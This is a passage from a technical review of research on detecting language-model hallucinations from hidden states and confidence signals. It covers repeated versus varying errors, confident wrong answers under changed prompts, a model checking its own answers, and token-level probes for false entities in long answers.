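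The theory covers small disturbances, but the noise added to the embeddings in Llama-3-8B was about 14 times as long as the embeddings themselves. Liew and colleagues take the good results at this scale as a sign that the difference in curvature extends over a wide region. The noise may instead obscure the question, so that the score measures how much the answer depends on the question.

The score's measured performance also depends on how researchers decide which answers are right. On the full datasets, it was the best method in all 12 tests when Liew and colleagues labeled answers by similarity in meaning, but in only 6 of 12 when they used word overlap. They report results for stubborn errors only with the labels based on meaning, and they did not compare the score with a trained probe.

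Curvature may track how often a fact appeared in the training text more than whether it is true. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method may flag rare facts, which a model often has to memorise from few examples. By the same reasoning, it should miss popular misconceptions, which appear in many passages. But its AUROC on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA was 0.66 to 0.70, so frequency may be only part of the explanation.

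### Repeated and varying errors in four models

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the difference between repeated and varying errors comes from how they are defined. The study sampled three answers per question from four models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. Two, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, write one token at a time. The other two, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps.

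A question counted as an error only if none of the three answers contained the correct one. The error was repeated if at least two answers matched, and varying if all three differed. For example, LLaDA answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer is football. Requiring two matching answers is a much looser standard than Tan and colleagues' 16.

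Disagreement between the three answers separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, and repeated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues point out that this comparison is nearly circular, because they used agreement both to define the groups and to score the answers. They therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the answers by how much the full replies overlapped in wording and by how similar they were in meaning. The difference in AUROC between varying and repeated errors shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

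Those scores still used the same replies that defined the groups. For LLaDA, Darshan and colleagues also drew 18 answers to each of 50 questions per dataset, using half to define the groups and the rest to score them. The difference remained clear on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly disappeared on PopQA, where it was 0.07 for words and 0.02 for meaning.

In the diffusion models, they could also test a signal from a single run. They recorded when the model settled on each answer token and how its confidence changed up to that point, then trained a classifier on these measurements. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.79 for repeated errors and 0.64 to 0.89 for varying ones. LLaDA's average confidence was about 0.95 for both right and wrong answers and had an AUROC of 0.50, so how it reached an answer was more informative than its average confidence. But these measurements are intermediate output probabilities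 and do not show what the model's hidden states contain.

The mix of errors affects how good a detector appears. If a share r of a model's errors are repeated, the overall AUROC is

r · AUROC(repeated) + (1 − r) · AUROC(varying).

LLaDA repeated 77% of its errors on TriviaQA, so disagreement's overall score, weighted across repeated and other errors, is 0.77 × 0.51 + 0.23 × 0.96, or about 0.61. Dream repeated only 16% of its errors on PopQA, and the overall score there is about 0.74, even though disagreement was worse at detecting both kinds of error. A benchmark result for one model may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the same detector will work on another.

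Across all models and datasets, the share of repeated errors ranged from 16% to 77%. It fell to between 7% and 56% when Darshan and colleagues counted answers as matching only if they entailed each other, so the figures depend heavily on how a match is defined. Under both definitions, Dream had the lowest share on every dataset.

Whether a wrong answer repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 of the 600 questions they shared. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on 17. On 67, each model repeated a wrong answer. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers, including *Bleak House*.

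## Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may give the same wrong answer every time it reads one prompt, but answer correctly when different text surrounds the question. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind that models make with high certainty. They tested Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

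Wrong answers to questions a model can answer should be the easiest errors to detect from its internal state. The model has learned the right answer, so a probe might detect the conflict between that answer and the output, much as Orgad and colleagues' probe could often pick the right answer out of 30 samples. If the model had never learned the fact, or had learned a falsehood instead, its internal state might contain nothing that contradicts the wrong answer.

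The model stores facts in its weights, and a fact affects the hidden states only if the model retrieves it while processing the prompt. If the model retrieves both the right and wrong answers but outputs the wrong one, the hidden states may still contain traces of the right one. If the prompt leads it to retrieve only the wrong answer, the hidden states may look like those behind a correct answer. High certainty suggests that the model retrieved only the wrong answer, because two competing answers would normally split the probability.

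### Three tests

Simhi and colleagues first test whether the model knows the answer. They show it three worked examples followed by the question and collect six answers, one greedy and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The question passes only if all six match the reference answer exactly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reports that about 65% of the questions in TriviaQA and just over 30% of those in Natural Questions passed. The models got all six answers wrong on nearly all the rest, and gave both right and wrong answers on only 3% to 5%.

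The next test puts the same question after a different introduction. In the "child" prompt, the user says they are working on a big school project, find some of the material hard and would like help with the tricky parts. One worked example follows, then the question. If the greedy answer is now wrong, it is a known-answer error, meaning a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under another prompt.

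Another of their prompts describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test. Alice is smarter, but Bob answers the questions. The prompt also contains deliberate spelling mistakes. A model that continues this text with a wrong answer may be writing what a weak student would write.

*HACK* answers this objection with plainer prompts. Some imitate ordinary requests, and human raters judged these neutral. Others ask for accurate answers, yet the models still wrongly answered 4% to 5% of the questions they knew from TriviaQA and 8% to 12% of those from Natural Questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Every prompt with a new introduction also has one worked example instead of three, which may cause some of these errors.

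The last test is whether the model's certainty exceeds a threshold. Simhi and colleagues measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, where a low value means high certainty.

### Setting the threshold

For each measure, Simhi and colleagues choose the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. This is the value of t that minimises

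(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t).

Suppose five right answers have certainties of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five wrong ones have 0.85, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 misclassifies only two answers, the wrong one at 0.85 and the right one at 0.3, and no threshold does better. One of the five wrong answers, or 20%, is above this threshold and so counts as certain.

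The threshold depends on the proportion of right answers to errors. With ten times as many right answers with the same certainties, the best threshold would drop to about 0.25, and 60% of the errors would count as certain. Right answers greatly outnumber errors on questions the model knows, so Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of each, which gave a stricter threshold.

Between 10% and 40% of known-answer errors exceeded the certainty threshold. *HACK* found a similar range, 9% to 43%, with its neutral prompts. However, these errors are "certain" only in a relative sense. For the base version of Mistral with the child prompt, the threshold on token probability was only 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9, much closer to certainty in the ordinary sense. This fits the evidence that instruction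 tuning makes output probabilities less informative.

Confident errors are rare as a share of all answers. With the neutral prompts, base Mistral gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer, and about 18% of those errors exceeded the threshold on token probability. Confident errors therefore affected roughly 1% of the questions it could answer, or just under. On Natural Questions, the corresponding figure is between 3% and 4%.

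### Whether the certain errors are noise

Any threshold on a noisy measure of certainty will leave some errors above it, so the high-certainty errors could be an arbitrary subset. To check, Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors under the child prompt with those under the Alice and Bob prompt. They divided the number of questions that produced such errors under both prompts by the number that did so under at least one.

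For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the certain errors overlapped by 27.4%, while random subsets of the known-answer errors of the same size overlapped by 3.6%. If each list had 100 questions, about 43 would be shared in the first case and 7 in the second. The certain errors overlapped more than the random subsets in all 36 combinations of model, dataset and measure, although the difference was sometimes modest. For Llama on Natural Questions with semantic entropy, the overlap was 7.1%, compared with 3.0% for the random subsets.

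A given model therefore reliably gives confident wrong answers to some questions. Faulty labels could produce the same pattern, because a model could confidently give a correct answer under both prompts and be marked wrong each time for not matching the expected wording exactly. Simhi and colleagues removed synonyms and near matches, which made up 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. A manual check in *HACK* found one essentially correct answer among 40 supposed errors. If that rate is typical and a fifth of errors are certain, faulty labels could account for at most about one in eight of the certain errors.

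Different models mostly make errors on different questions, even when they know the answers. *HACK* found an overlap of only 9% to 16% between two models' errors on questions whose answers both models knew. A second model's hidden states, which Tan and colleagues used to catch self-consistent errors, might therefore help catch these errors too.

### Reading and repairing known-answer errors

*HACK* tests whether steering the model can make it produce the right answer, much as Marks and Tegmark steered a model with their truth direction. The researchers subtract the average activity for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then add a multiple of this difference in the 48 attention heads whose activity best separates correct answers from wrong ones. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of known-answer errors on TriviaQA, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had failed in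 all six attempts.

The difference is some evidence, though limited, that the model can still reach the stored answer. The model already answers the first group correctly under another prompt, so many kinds of disturbance might bring some of those answers back. Also, roughly 80% or more of the known-answer errors stayed wrong.

Linear probes could separate correct answers from errors on questions the model could answer. For Llama on TriviaQA, a probe trained under one prompt did less than 5% worse under others. Orgad and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different tasks. However, the prompts all used questions from the same dataset, and the errors under any two of them overlapped by 29% to 47%. Unless the researchers kept shared questions out of the test data, a probe could have succeeded partly by recognising particular questions.

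Neither result isolates the errors a model makes with high certainty. The first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested only detectors based on the model's certainty, which missed many of these errors almost by definition. In the published version, Simhi and colleagues added a probe and reported that it outperformed existing methods on them.

*HACK* describes a linear probe that reads the last token's hidden state at layer 15. If the probe predicts an error, the system withholds the answer. The researchers repeated confident errors in the probe's training data until they made up 65% of it. They measured the share of confident errors that each method caught. On Natural Questions, averaged over six models, prompts designed to make the model more careful did worst, followed by certainty-based methods and an ordinary probe. The probe with the altered training data did best, with a gain of 1%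 to 5% over existing methods.

This gain is small and may not reflect better discrimination. A probe trained on more errors tends to flag more answers, which raises the share of errors caught even if the probe ranks answers no better. The ordinary probe did almost as well on errors made with certainty as on errors in general, while certainty-based methods did much worse. This result is more informative because it shows that hidden states contain some information about these errors that output certainty lacks. But the ordinary probe was still slightly worse on them, so a stored right answer does not seem to make them especially easy to detect.

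### Errors that another wording can repair

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, compared errors on questions the model can sometimes answer with errors on questions it never answers correctly. They rephrased each question up to 30 times without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion (in plainer terms, a repairable error). If none did, they called it a confabulation (an unrepairable error). A third group contains questions the model never answered correctly but for which it expressed uncertainty at least once.

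An error counts as repairable if the model gives the right answer at least once, so more attempts can only move errors from unrepairable to repairable. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rephrasings gave much the same labels as 30. They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

The table shows how Kim and colleagues sorted the wrong answers, and the average results for seven methods based on uncertainty. For the lower half, they sorted the errors after adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". In both halves, they ran the methods on the original questions without that instruction.

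| | Unrepairable | Repairable | Uncertainty expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorted without the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by the methods | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Corrected, if detected | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| **Sorted with the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the methods | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, if detected | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

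When the prompt invited the model to express uncertainty, it did so for most of the unrepairable errors, which moved them into the third group. The remaining 4% are errors for which no version of the prompt produced a right answer or an admission of doubt. On average, the methods missed half of these errors, although results varied widely between methods.

Repairable errors were much easier to correct, which agrees with the steering results in *HACK*. But the four detection methods that used internal signals, alone or with other signals, caught more of the unrepairable errors than of the repairable ones, regardless of how many rephrasings Kim and colleagues used to sort them. One would expect the opposite if a stored right answer made an error easier to detect.

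Unfamiliarity could explain the reversal. When a model never answers a question correctly, it has often learned little about the subject, and both Cheang et al. and Ferrando et al. found that hidden states reflect such gaps well. That signal is missing when the model has the relevant knowledge but uses it badly.

The comparison is an imperfect test of the expectation because Kim and colleagues use a much looser standard of knowledge than Simhi and colleagues. For the median repairable question, Gemma answered only 17% of the rephrasings correctly, and Llama 13%. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt has a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. The repairable group therefore includes both facts the model recalls reliably and facts it rarely recalls.

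Kim and colleagues also define confidence differently, counting any answer that expresses no uncertainty as confident, even if the model gave it a low probability. Their results therefore do not show how well internal signals detect the errors that Simhi and colleagues would call certain.

### Errors caused by a misleading keyword

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, suggest why a model might give a wrong answer despite having the knowledge to avoid it. In their example, a prompt asks the model which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, but the second rules out Clapton, and the model chooses him anyway. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training text associates the label's name more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart, and that this association outweighs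 the second clue.

They express this as a competition between two "keys", k_r and k_w, which are learned associations that lead to the right and the wrong answer. Under some simplifying assumptions, the odds of the right answer are proportional to

[π(k_r)/π(k_w)] × [P(x|k_r)/P(x|k_w)],

where π is how common each association was in training and P(x|k) is how strongly the question x is tied to it. Suppose the right association was half as common as the wrong one, and the question is tied to it only a third as strongly. If nothing else favours either answer, the odds are 1/6 and the right answer's probability is 1/7, or about 14%. The model would then give the wrong answer with a probability of 86%, although it has learned everything it needs.

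To test the effect of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and trained the last four layers of three existing models on facts about them, showing some facts more often than others. The more unequal the exposure, the more the models' answers favoured the person linked to the fact shown more often. At the greatest imbalance, the measured difference in preference was 0.56 for Ministral-3, 0.23 for Qwen2.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2.

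They also neutralised individual keywords in ScientistQA questions by replacing each keyword's embedding with an average embedding. This changed the model's relative preference between the two answers by an average of 0.45 log-probability per token when the model answered wrongly and 0.50 when it answered correctly. A strong dependence on one keyword is therefore not itself a sign of error. Pairs of keywords that pushed towards opposite answers were somewhat more common when the model was wrong (19% of pairs, compared with 14% when it was right).

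Tong and colleagues built a detector that removes the most influential keyword from the input and measures how the model's output changes between two candidate answers. If the original answer was wrong, the remaining clues often favour the right one, whereas if it was correct, the model tends to become undecided between the two. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on ScientistQA questions for which the model had the relevant knowledge. Because it relies on changing the input and comparing two answers, its success does not show that a probe could find the same conflict between clues in a single hidden state.

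Tong and colleagues expect this approach to work best when part of the prompt distracts the model. They recommend uncertainty measures for answers that vary between attempts, and outside evidence when the model has learned something false. Their formula does not directly explain the errors that Simhi and colleagues found. It assumes that the text around the question favours neither association, but Simhi and colleagues kept the question the same and changed only that text.

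## A model judging its own finished answer

A model that answers a question wrongly under one prompt and correctly under another might detect its error if it reread its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. The model answered each question, stated its confidence, judged whether its answer was correct and then answered again. They also read and altered the model's hidden states to find where the judgement comes from.

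### First-order and second-order confidence

Their hypothesis comes from research on human decisions. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares several models of how people become confident in a choice. (Daw also co-wrote the Gemma study.) Suppose a person must decide whether a pattern is moving right (d = 1) or left (d = −1). The person receives a noisy signal X, normally distributed around d with standard deviation σ, and chooses "right" if X is above 0.

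First-order confidence comes from the same signal as the choice. If both directions are equally likely, the probability that the choice is correct is

1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²)).

At σ = 1 and X = 0.2, the person chooses "right" with a confidence of 0.60. The formula never gives a value below 0.5, because a signal that favoured "left" would have led the person to choose "left". A purely first-order system therefore cannot conclude that its choice was probably wrong.

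Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can disagree with the choice. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate "postdecisional" case, in which the person adds new evidence to the old. If the first signal was 0.2 and a second signal of the same quality is −1, the two add up to −0.8, and the probability that the choice of "right" was correct falls to 1/(1 + e^1.6), or 0.17. In the full second-order model, the evaluation has no direct access to the first signal, so it also uses the choice as a clue to what that signal was.

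Kumaran and colleagues treat token probability as a language model's first-order signal. A model that answers greedily picks the most probable token, so this signal gives it no reason to prefer another, and they conclude that a first-order model could not detect its own errors. This is strictly true only when there are two options. On an open question, the most probable answer may have a probability of just 0.3, and a first-order model could then correctly report that its answer is probably wrong. But if the model judges its answers this way, token probability should predict which ones it rejects.

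### What the model does when it checks

The first prompt allowed no explanation, so most answers were one to three tokens long. The model chose its confidence from ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then received a new prompt containing the question, its answer, and an instruction to reply Y or N for whether the answer was correct.

Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At these rates, about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong, so a rejection is good evidence of an error. A confirmation is much weaker evidence of a correct answer, because about 18% of the confirmed answers were wrong, compared with about 24% of all answers.

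When the model answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong ones it had endorsed. About a third of these changes produced a correct answer.

Some of the improvement may not have come from checking. The prompt for the second answer did not forbid explanations, and the replies often contained reasoning, which might have helped the model find the right answer. The longer replies were also harder to score. Kumaran and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to score both answers. It agreed with a simple text match on 93% of first answers but only 84% of second ones, although the text match may have been wrong in many of those disagreements.

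Token probability and stated confidence separated right from wrong first answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. Among wrong answers, however, token probability had an AUROC of only 0.53 for predicting which ones the model would endorse, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. The model's verdict therefore does not simply reflect the probability it gave to its answer.

### The line break after the answer

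In the checking prompt, a line break separates the answer from the request to verify it. The hidden state at the line break can depend on the question and the whole answer, but not on the request, which comes later. If this state predicts the verdict, the model must have begun to evaluate the answer before it reached the request. But this evaluation happens while the model reads the answer back, so it may not have happened when the model first wrote the answer.

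The hidden state at the last answer token can also encode an evaluation of the answer, but it has to represent the answer too, and the two are hard to separate. The line break is not part of the answer, so its hidden state is easier to interpret.

In a companion paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had already linked this position to stated confidence. They asked whether Gemma works out its confidence only when a prompt requests it. They copied the hidden state at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into the run for a question with high stated confidence. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. These changes were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence.

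They then blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the final token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the confidence ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. This suggests that the model evaluates the answer while processing it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it to produce the rating. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the many tokens in between.

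In the same paper, the hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probability together explained 10%. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. All the paper's authors work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and the paper discloses this as a conflict of interest. They found a similar role for the line break in two models from other developers, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small.

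### What the probe predicts

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the verdict from the hidden state at the line break. The table shows results for layer 30 of Gemma's 62. In every row, the probe predicts whether the model will output Y or N, not whether its answer is true.

| Answers compared | How the probe was trained | AUROC for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All | On all answers | 0.986 |
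| Wrong answers only | On all answers | 0.892 |
| Wrong answers only | Separately, on wrong answers | 0.958 |

The two lower figures measure how well the probe separates errors the model will reject from errors it will endorse. Both use only wrong answers, so they don't show how well a monitor could tell right answers from wrong ones.

The model confirms 98% of its correct answers but rejects only 32% of its wrong ones. Counting ties as half, the verdict alone therefore has an AUROC of roughly (0.98 + 0.32)/2, or 0.65, for correctness. A probe that predicted every Y and N perfectly would do no better, while token probability had an AUROC of 0.76. The probe's graded score could contain more information than a single letter, but it correlated more strongly with the strength of the verdict (0.91), measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N, than with correctness (0.46).

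The probe still provides information that the model's other outputs do not. For all answers, the best combination of token probability, stated confidence and actual correctness predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.908. Among wrong answers, the best combination reached only 0.715. The wording and length of the question and answer predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.564, so the probe was not relying on simple features of the text.

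A probe trained on MNLI, a task in which the model judges how two sentences are logically related, predicted the model's verdicts on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.934, but a probe trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.587 on MNLI. Orgad and colleagues found that probes for correctness mostly transferred poorly between tasks. A model's tendency to confirm an answer may transfer better than a signal that the answer is right.

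### Restoring and removing the signal

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information at the line break. They measured its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones with a statistic from psychology,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of correct answers it confirms, F is the share of wrong answers it endorses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the model confirms both kinds equally often, d′ is 0. For shares of 98% and 68%, it is 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6.

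On a sample of 1,000 questions, Gemma had a d′ of 1.17. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered d′ to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 30 then raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the state at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from that state too.

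Removing the signal at the line break, by replacing the state there with an average, had no effect on d′, so the model does not need this position to check its answer. In layer 27, d′ was 0.82 after removing the state of the last answer token and 0.31 after removing both states, so the two positions seem to carry overlapping information. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

These experiments show that the state at the line break can support error detection. It is less clear what that state contains, because restoring it might bring back information about the answer that later layers then evaluate. The swaps in the companion paper make this explanation less likely for stated confidence, but the tests of the verdict included no such swap.

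### Predicting which corrections succeed

Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which changes would produce a correct answer. A combination of token probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict had an AUROC of only 0.475, while the probe at the line break reached 0.614. The score below 0.5 probably reflects noise, so it is fairer to compare the probe with chance (0.5), and by that standard its signal is weak. In Qwen, the corresponding scores were 0.575 and 0.679.

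Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the hidden state indicates whether the model has the knowledge to correct its error, but it might only indicate how easy the question is. To check, they sampled 20 answers to each question and added the share of correct ones to the other signals. Adding the probe still raised the AUROC for predicting a correct second answer from 0.915 to 0.934. However, the high starting value suggests that this test covered a broader and easier set of answers than the 856 changed errors, so question difficulty may still explain the weak signal among those errors.

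### How far the second-order account holds

Kumaran and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that language models spontaneously implement a second-order confidence architecture. The weak link between token probability and the verdict supports part of this claim. So does a test in the companion paper, where altering the hidden state from which Gemma computes the first token of its answer had no effect on its stated confidence.

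But the average token probability is only a rough measure of the first-order signal, because it leaves out how the probability was spread over rival answers. Error detection also doesn't require a second-order system in Fleming and Daw's sense, since the postdecisional model in their simulations detects errors too. Gemma does further computation when it rereads its answer, which may amount to adding new evidence to the old. In people, both confidence and error detection seem to depend on processing after the decision (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012, *Metacognition in human decision-making*).

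Fleming and Daw's second-order model is distinctive because making a choice can change confidence even when the evidence stays the same. In one simulation, the second signal was exactly neutral, but confidence was about 0.7 instead of 0.5 because the calculation included the fact that the system's choices were usually right. None of the experiments on Gemma held the evidence constant and varied only the choice.

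*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which models' stated confidence predicted correctness better after they had answered than before, though usually only modestly. The largest gains were in mathematics, where a written solution gives the model more to evaluate. The improvement could therefore come from extra evidence in the text.

The findings are consistent with a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, but they do not show which of Fleming and Daw's models best describes that evaluation.

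### Commitment and correctness

A later paper by the same lead author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), gives a less favourable account of what this evaluation measures. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

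A model's confidence can be expected to predict whether it withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. If a model withheld every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence would predict that decision perfectly, even if the confidence depended only on evidence about the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49).

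The hidden states showed the same contrast. In Gemma 4 31B, probes applied just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. This would also explain why the earlier probe predicted the verdict almost perfectly even though the verdict was a poor indicator of whether the answer was correct.

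*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases in which stated confidence was close to useless while probes on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. Its interpretation is more optimistic, that the model has the information but fails to express it. Kumaran's results suggest that better expression would help only partly, because the state behind stated confidence contains much more information about the model's later decision than about correctness.

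Results for stated confidence can also depend on the prompt and the model. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks use a single prompt, although the wording affects the ratings. Kumaran found the same overall pattern with two rating formats and two versions of the later prompt. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a drop in stated confidence during conversations with Qwen2.5-7B that did not appear in other models.

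Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, question whether a model's self-assessment contains anything specific to that model. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. When one model was confident and another was not, the difference barely predicted which would do better.

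Moran and Whiting's result does not directly contradict the Gemma study, because they asked models about ability without showing them a finished answer and did not examine hidden states. Their result also concerns what models say without special training, whereas Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to improve models' decisions about whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. But Moran and Whiting's result raises the possibility that another model, given the same text, could evaluate an answer as well as Gemma does.

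### Errors the model endorses

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not written. For 1,929 questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write false answers and presented them to Gemma as coming from a "candidate". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question. In the same test, it endorsed 59% of its own errors.

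This may not be a bias towards its own answers, because the comparison is uneven. Gemma could answer most of the 1,929 questions correctly, whereas its own errors came only from questions it had failed. When it replaced one of GPT-4o's false answers, the new answer was correct 83% to 89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own. Its ability to reject a wrong answer therefore seems to depend heavily on whether it can retrieve the right one.

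Gemma's average stated confidence was higher for the errors it endorsed than for those it rejected, so checking tends to miss the more confident errors. A probe on the hidden state at the line break predicted which endorsed errors the model would change anyway, with an AUROC of 0.867, but this is again a prediction of the model's behaviour. To catch the errors that checking misses, a monitor would have to separate them from the correct answers the model also endorses, and none of these probe scores measures that.

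*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) gives one reason to expect that a model will have difficulty judging its own answers. When researchers trained models to predict their own accuracy, the ability to track how consistent their answers were carried over to new kinds of question, but the ability to track whether they were correct did not. If Gemma checks its answers in a similar way, it would be most likely to endorse the errors it repeats every time.

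## Flagging false details in long answers

Gemma's answers in the checking experiments were very short. A long answer about a disease or a court case can contain dozens of names, dates and citations, most of them right, so a reader given a single verdict on the whole answer still won't know which details to doubt. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes that score every token as the model writes it.

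They also showed Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B a sentence from the model's own answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The replies had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. Fine-tuning the models for this task barely helped.

### Labelling details with web search

A probe for long answers needs training examples with the false details marked. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts for factual information, and wrote about ten times as many of their own. The new prompts covered specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark American court cases. Every prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to make something up.

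Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then checked each answer. It picked out entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. An entity counted as supported only if it was real and correct in context. Obeso and colleagues treated entities with either of the other two labels as false. They discarded any entity whose text did not appear word for word in the answer, because Claude occasionally labelled things the model had never written.

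They chose entities over whole claims because an entity occupies definite tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears. But many false claims contain only real entities. One answer described a treaty as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Jackson was a real senator, so if the claim is false, the error is in how it connects its parts. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the median marked entity was only five tokens long.

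Claude's labels contain many mistakes. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them, but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. If these rates hold and one entity in five is false, then among 1,000 entities Claude would correctly mark about 161 as false and wrongly mark about 126, so 44% of its "false" labels would be mistaken. Many of the mistakes probably concern true details that are hard to confirm online, in which case the probe partly learns to detect obscure details.

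### Scoring each token

The probe is linear. It takes the hidden state h_i of each token i at a layer about 95% of the way through the network and estimates the probability p_i that the token belongs to a false entity. An entity's score is the highest p_i among its tokens.

Training has to deal with the fact that an entity is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

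L = (1 − ω) Σ w_i·ℓ(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ ℓ(y_s, max p_i).

Here ℓ is the usual loss for a right-or-wrong label, without the penalty on large weights. The first sum runs over all tokens, and the second runs over entities, taking the maximum within each entity s. The labels y_i and y_s are 1 for false and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, which are far more numerous and would otherwise dominate.

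Suppose a false entity has three tokens, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the entity adds −ln 0.1 − ln 0.2 − ln 0.9, or about 4.0, to the first sum, mostly because of the low scores on two uninformative tokens. It adds only −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, to the second sum, because one high score is enough to keep that term small. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at the start and can later focus on the most informative one in each entity.

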